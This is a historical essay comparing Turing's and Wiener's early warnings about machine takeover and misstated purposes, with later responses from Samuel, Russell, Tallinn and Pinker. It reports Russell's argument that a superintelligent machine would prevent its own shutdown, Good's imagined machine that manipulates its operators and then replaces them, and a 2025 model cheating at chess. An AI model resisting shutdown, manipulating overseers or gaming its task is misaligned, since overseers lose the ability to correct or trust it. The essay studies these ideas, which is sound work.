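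Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have were specified in advance by its programmer, or are "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. In Samuel's view, anyone who thought otherwise believed either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Newspapers also carried IBM's side, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 page on which IBM experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat.

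Samuel also repeated the belief that Wiener had attacked, that nothing comes out of a machine which people have not put in. His own program is a good test of it. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener imagined a program that judges moves by command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. It might begin by weighting these 9, 4 and 4, and after studying its past games change the weights to 10, 3 and 2. Suppose that it has to choose between two moves, with illustrative scores on those three points:

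| Weights | Move A (scores 2, 0, 0) | Move B (scores 1, 1, 2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 4 | 18 | 21 | B |
| 10, 3, 2 | 20 | 17 | A |

The programmer wrote the rule for changing the weights. But the new weights also depend on the program's past games and opponents, so he did not choose move A and may not have expected it. Samuel's claim is true only if "put in" covers everything that follows from the program and its experience, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Turing had made much the same reply to Ada Lovelace.

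Wiener could have accepted most of what Samuel said. The bottle factory has no will; it carries out the intention its owner specified in advance, and he goes bankrupt because he specified the wrong thing. Samuel's reply works against the genie and the resentful slave, and against anyone who expects machines to rebel. It doesn't answer the argument about misstated purposes, which is strongest when the machine does exactly what its programmer told it to do.

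A defender of Samuel could say that this is ordinary human error and that the programmer is to blame. Wiener would probably have agreed, since he wrote in 1952 about our own stupidities and shortcomings. His point was that a fast machine can do a lot on the basis of an error before anyone notices it.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and he judged those fears "largely unjustified". But in the same comments he explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. By Samuel's account, that reason no longer held in 1981, because computers had improved faster than Wiener foresaw and engineers were promising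 a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. Samuel added that the automatic factory, which Wiener had worried about, was still not fully a reality.

### Correcting the machine in time

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener paid more attention to how people could intervene. When people pursue a goal themselves, they usually get feedback along the way, so they can turn back if something is wrong. The danger is much greater when the feedback stays inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over when he saw a tree coming.

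If the designers cannot intervene once the machine is running, they have to foresee every step. People normally look only some way ahead and deal with new difficulties as they arise. Wiener thought careless statements of purpose had done relatively little harm in the past because people lacked the technical means to pursue those purposes very far.

Many engineers at the time trusted failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A pump, for instance, might be designed to empty itself rather than explode. Wiener considered such devices useful and perhaps necessary, but they protect people only from dangers that somebody has already recognised. The factory owner would have installed a device to stop production when the warehouse was full only if he had foreseen that it might fill up, and in that case he could have given the factory a better purpose to begin with.

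Wiener also suspected that some people wanted machines to make decisions so that they could avoid responsibility themselves. He compared this to giving a firing squad some blank cartridges, which lets each man believe he may not have fired a fatal shot. He expected the official who pushed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

Wiener's remedy was to combine people and machines and let people judge the results. Translation was his main example. A learning machine needs some test of good performance, and he doubted that linguists could write a complete set of rules for a good translation. One partial test was to have one machine translate an English text into Danish, have another translate it back, and check whether the result was recognisably equivalent to the original. But he preferred to have an expert translator teach the machine and choose among the versions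 it produced. A machine could also help with medical diagnosis, but he thought one that completed the diagnosis without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

Human review of a machine's proposals requires enough time and a competent judge. People often use machines for their speed, and a human critic slows them down. For nuclear war, Wiener could find no experts to judge the proposals, because nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons.

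## How the two warnings compare, and how later writers joined them

Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, had learning machines in mind, and denied that a machine can do only what its maker foresaw. Both warnings depend on that denial, because a maker who foresaw everything a machine would do could prevent the harm. They differed on most other points.

| | Turing | Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| Must the machine be cleverer than people? | Yes | No, only too fast for them to correct |
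| Would switching it off work? | Perhaps, but we would still feel humbled | Only if people find out in time that they should |
| Are its surprises welcome? | Yes, as a pupil's are to a teacher | Not when it acts fast and irrevocably |
| How near is the danger? | Within a thousand years, if it comes at all | Already a practical problem for workers in 1947; no date for the rest |
| Whose jobs are at stake? | Mathematicians and other intellectuals, and the staff who tend the computer | Factory hands and people who make routine decisions |
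| What should people do? | He proposed nothing | Check the purpose, let people judge the results, refuse some kinds of work |

Turing's danger requires a machine cleverer than people and Wiener's does not, so either man could be right even if the other were wrong. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) gives a modern example of Wiener's danger, a share-trading program that has little intelligence but acts so fast that things go disastrously wrong almost instantly. Conversely, a machine far cleverer than people might take control even if they had stated its purpose perfectly.

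*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, similarly separates the question of whether people can control a very powerful AI from the question of whether it behaves in ways that are good for them. It treats keeping control of a badly behaved AI as worse than losing control of a well-behaved one. Turing's prediction is only about control, since he doesn't say whether the machines would rule well. Wiener would probably have reversed the ranking wherever people can see what the machine is doing, because a badly worded order does little harm if the factory owner checks in every week.

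Wiener's reply to Dubarle about the governing machine, quoted in *The history of digital ethics* (2025), concerned the control that a machine's owners have over everyone else, which Turing did not discuss. Such a machine obeys its owners and serves exactly the purpose they intended, and the people who suffer are those who had no say in it.

*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) credits Turing with being the only computer pioneer to notice that human computers, most of them women, were about to lose their jobs. The claim holds only if Wiener doesn't count as a computer pioneer, since he was also worrying about automation and employment in 1947, the same year as Turing, though more about factories and offices than computing rooms.

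### How the two names came together

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline, ending in 1993, of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. It has a 1951 entry for Turing's idea that machines might take over soon after they became intelligent. It has no entry for Wiener, although it includes the idea for which people now cite him. Muehlhauser credits that idea to Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines built "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere in every part of life and lobotomise people who resist. He credits I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, with the idea that machines need to be given the aim of serving people, which Good wrote about in 1959.

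It is reasonable for a timeline of firsts to list Williamson instead of Wiener, because Williamson's story came out before Wiener wrote about wishes and genies. But the timeline also leaves out Wiener's explanation of why people may correct a machine too late, which was his own contribution. Philosophers had not forgotten Wiener by 1974, when Laszlo Versenyi, whose article on robot morality Muehlhauser lists, discussed what he called Wiener's "slave paradox", the wish for a machine that is both independent and subservient.

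Muehlhauser concluded that such ideas grow gradually as they pass from mind to mind, rather than arriving all at once in "a Few Great Men". This is a fair caution about pairing Turing with Wiener, since readers who focus on two famous names can easily overlook the contributions of a novelist and a statistician.

Wiener and Turing appear together in *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019), a collection of 25 essays. The book was built around Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, so its contributors had a reason to mention Wiener whatever they thought of him. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped develop Skype and has given much of his wealth to work on catastrophic risks, also mentioned Turing.

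In *Dissident Messages*, Tallinn (2019) compares the warning about AI to the message of the dissidents in Soviet Estonia, where he grew up. The dissidents said plainly that the occupation must end, and people with more to lose repeated this in weaker forms until the original message prevailed. Tallinn first read the warning about AI on Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog, and only later learned of Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control. He also counts half a dozen hints in Wiener's book at the problem of controlling machines. He concludes that the pioneers of AI were themselves the "original dissidents".

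Tallinn cites Turing and Wiener for different dangers. He cites Turing for the danger that human brains will no longer shape the future more than anything else does, and Wiener mainly for social risks, such as governments relying carelessly on decisions made by machines. He thinks focusing on social risks understates the problem, because a superintelligent machine might change Earth's temperature or air so much that people could not live there. He finds worrying about jobs "stunningly parochial" by comparison.

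His account of Wiener fits the 1950 book better than the 1960 article, where Wiener warned that a machine playing by badly chosen rules could lead to a nation's destruction. The comparison with dissidents also suits Wiener better than Turing, since Wiener publicly refused to do war work and Turing didn't ask anyone to stop anything.

In a review quoted on downes.ca, Evan Selinger complained that *Possible Minds* mostly underplays "supersized corporate ambitions". Tallinn, one of the contributors, is a partial exception. He calls big corporations nonhuman machines with their own interests, and supports this with Wiener's remark about organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods".

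### Stuart Russell's combined argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also contributed to *Possible Minds*, and took the title of his essay, "The Purpose Put Into the Machine", from Wiener. His book *Human Compatible* came out later in 2019. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had attributed fears of AI to ignorance. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book, that Turing, Wiener, Good, Marvin Minsky and Bill Gates had all raised concerns, and that nobody could call them unqualified.

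Russell's answer to Etzioni relies only on Turing's and Wiener's competence, so it doesn't matter that they were concerned about different things. The answer is a good one, but it cannot show that the two men were right, since Samuel was just as well qualified and thought Wiener was wrong.

Russell also writes that Turing raised the possibility of turning machines off but "did not put much faith in it", which is a little stronger than what Turing said. Russell's own objection is that a superintelligent machine will expect people to try this and will take steps to prevent it. Even a machine with no desire to live would do so if it saw that it could not reach its objective once it was off.

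Neither Turing nor Wiener gave that reason. Good came close to giving it in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, sees that they are well paid, and picks older men who are not worried about losing their jobs. The machine later replaces them with robots.

Russell's argument combines a badly stated purpose, which was Wiener's concern, with a machine cleverer than people, which was Turing's, and each addresses a weakness in the other. Turing gave no reason why a cleverer machine should end up in charge. In Russell's argument, people who can stop the machine can also prevent it from reaching its objective, so the machine has a reason to take charge. Wiener's factory owner could save himself by looking at the warehouse sooner, but that might not work against a machine that expected him to look and hid the bottles.

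In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, as Prospect reports, Russell said that putting the wrong objective into a superintelligent machine creates "a conflict that we are bound to lose". His argument is more complete than either of the earlier ones, but it depends on more assumptions. His conclusion that we are bound to lose requires a machine that can outwit us, while Wiener's warning applies even to a fast machine of no great intelligence.

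His remedy resembles Wiener's. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people prefer, to learn it from how people behave, and so to keep checking whether they are doing the right thing. This would make human feedback part of the machine's task. But people would still have to answer the machine's questions in time, which Wiener considered the main difficulty.

### Pairings since 2023

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of risks that AI poses to whole societies, gives the clearest short account of the two warnings together. It cites Turing's two talks of 1951 and Wiener's article of 1960. It describes Wiener's worry that it would be difficult to make "the purpose put into the machine" match what people actually prefer, but says only that Turing expressed a warning. It credits Good with identifying the threat that machines might improve themselves rapidly and escape control.

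This separates the dangers and gets the dates right, but it gives Wiener only a single phrase and leaves out the unemployed and the war games. Most of *TASRA*'s categories depend on what the creators of a technology intended and how well it serves those intentions, so the bottle factory would clearly fit among them. Another category covers harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible. Butler's argument that competition forces people to adopt better machines would fit there.

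*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) pairs the men as founders rather than as people who gave warnings. It describes Wiener's cybernetics as an attempt to reproduce the intelligence of animals, and Turing as one of the first to see that this aim was too limited and to ask about human intelligence. In its assessment, AI has so far come closer to Wiener's aim, because animals also share the abilities to recognise, predict and learn from reward. This assessment concerns the systems' mechanisms rather than how well they perform. Even if it is right, Wiener's warning would still apply, because he thought a machine could do great harm without matching human intelligence.

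### What the quotations leave out

Turing's sentence about machines taking control ends with a reference to *Erewhon*. Muehlhauser, Tallinn and a column on Russell published by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) all omit that reference when they quote the sentence. The cut removes the only hint of how machines might come to power, and the only sign in that sentence that Turing had a satire in mind. All three also omit the passage just before the prediction, where Turing teases intellectuals. Readers who know only the shortened version cannot judge whether Turing was being ironic.

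Russell does something similar with the May talk. His quotation goes almost directly from our feeling "greatly humbled" to our anxiety, omitting Turing's remarks about pigs and rats and his description of the danger as "remote but not astronomically remote". In the abstract of a later talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, Russell says that Turing was right to be concerned but wrong to think doom inevitable. Turing did say we should expect the machines to take control, but he did not call this doom or say that nothing could prevent it.

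Prospect misdates three Turing quotations. After describing the 1950 paper, it introduces them as things he said "at the time", but all three are from 1951. The lines about outstripping our feeble powers and taking control come from the heretical talk, and the line between them, "and then where should we be?", comes from the May broadcast. The mistake is in the magazine's own narration, not in its quotations from Russell, so there is no reason to blame him for it. The APC column gives the right year.

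The date matters because the 1950 paper is Turing's most careful public statement on thinking machines, and a prediction of takeover would carry more weight there than at the end of a radio talk. Turing wrote the heretical talk for *The '51 Society*, a programme in which a guest spoke and a panel then discussed the talk. The regular panellists included Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. This format gave Turing good reason to be provocative, though he may still have meant what he wrote.

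Histories that begin with Turing's 1950 paper can also miss the warning altogether. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Burden and colleagues (2023) open their account of early ideas about AI safety with Turing's admission in that paper that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". They use it to show how speculative the subject was before 2000, but Turing was referring to his view that machines could think, not to any danger from them.

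### The warnings as false alarms

Some writers cite the same warnings to reassure people. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past panics about technology, wrote an essay that Freethink reprinted under a headline calling Wiener "the original alarmist". The essay says that the debate has hardly changed in 75 years and that Wiener's prophecies, like Butler's, "didn't come true". It also mocks the claim that this time is different.

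Proudfoot made a similar point using the newspapers of Turing's day. In the mid-1940s they warned that the "controlled monster" could soon become "the monster in control" and turn people into "degenerate serfs". In 2015, before much of the progress AI has now made, she wrote that history was repeating itself and that modern pundits usually overstated how far AI had come.

Whether Wiener was wrong depends on the prediction. By Samuel's account, the factories without workers that Wiener predicted had still not fully arrived in 1981, and Pessimists Archive can fairly count that against him. The essay also quotes his 1949 statement that machines will do what people ask, and "not what we ought to ask them to do". This claim is different because it sets no date by which it must come true, and the model that cheated at chess in 2025 is a small example of what it describes.

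A reader of Pessimists Archive replied that these people gave no date, so it is hard to tell whether they were wrong or described something still to come. The reader is right about machines taking control, because Wiener set no date for it and more than nine hundred of Turing's thousand years remain. Turing's prediction was also conditional on machines that think, so the decades without such machines could not test it. But if the time that has passed could not have refuted these warnings, their not having been refuted is no evidence for them.

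Past failed warnings may still be a reason to put less trust in people who sound alarms. Russell makes fun of the argument that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. Pessimists Archive makes a better argument, based on the record of the people giving warnings rather than the record of machines. But a fair use of that record would also count the warnings about technology that came true, which a collection of panics is unlikely to include.

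### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker, another contributor to *Possible Minds*, is more critical of Wiener. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he describes Wiener's book as "here and there" an early example of dark warnings about technology. He thinks today's versions of those warnings are "repeatedly refuted by the course of events". He mentions Turing only as a theorist of computation.

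Pinker finds a contradiction in Wiener, who admired open societies because information about how people are faring can change how those societies are governed. Pinker thinks such a society can adapt technology to human purposes. He notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. He does not claim that events refuted Wiener in particular. His main historical evidence is about surveillance, where he argues that freedom of speech has depended on laws and institutions and hardly at all on technology.

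Wiener could have welcomed this as an example of feedback. But accident statistics are useful because accidents are common and most people survive each one and can learn from it. His worst case was a nuclear war, and people could not learn from a long series of those. Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, so having one is no reason for anyone to stop pointing it out.

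Pinker also thinks stories about misstated purposes refute themselves, because they assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to rearrange matter would be too stupid to understand what they meant. In his view, interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. Russell answers that a machine may understand that its plan causes problems for people but give those problems no weight, because nobody included them in its objective. Pinker's objection also doesn't apply to Wiener's own examples, since neither the bottle factory nor the war-game machine is all-powerful or needs to understand anybody.

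Pinker's remarks about speed bear more directly on Wiener's warning. He argues that a machine has to learn about the world by interacting with it, and the world moves at its own pace, so faster processors do not speed up its understanding at the same rate. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could surpass us overnight, but it is much less help to the factory owner, whose machine can keep filling the warehouse without learning anything new.

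Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, criticized Wiener on different grounds. Lloyd (2019), in *Possible Minds*, called *The Human Use of Human Beings* both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". He thought Wiener went wrong when he extended cybernetics to human beings. Wiener's warning about machines could still be right even if Lloyd's criticism of his theory of people is correct.
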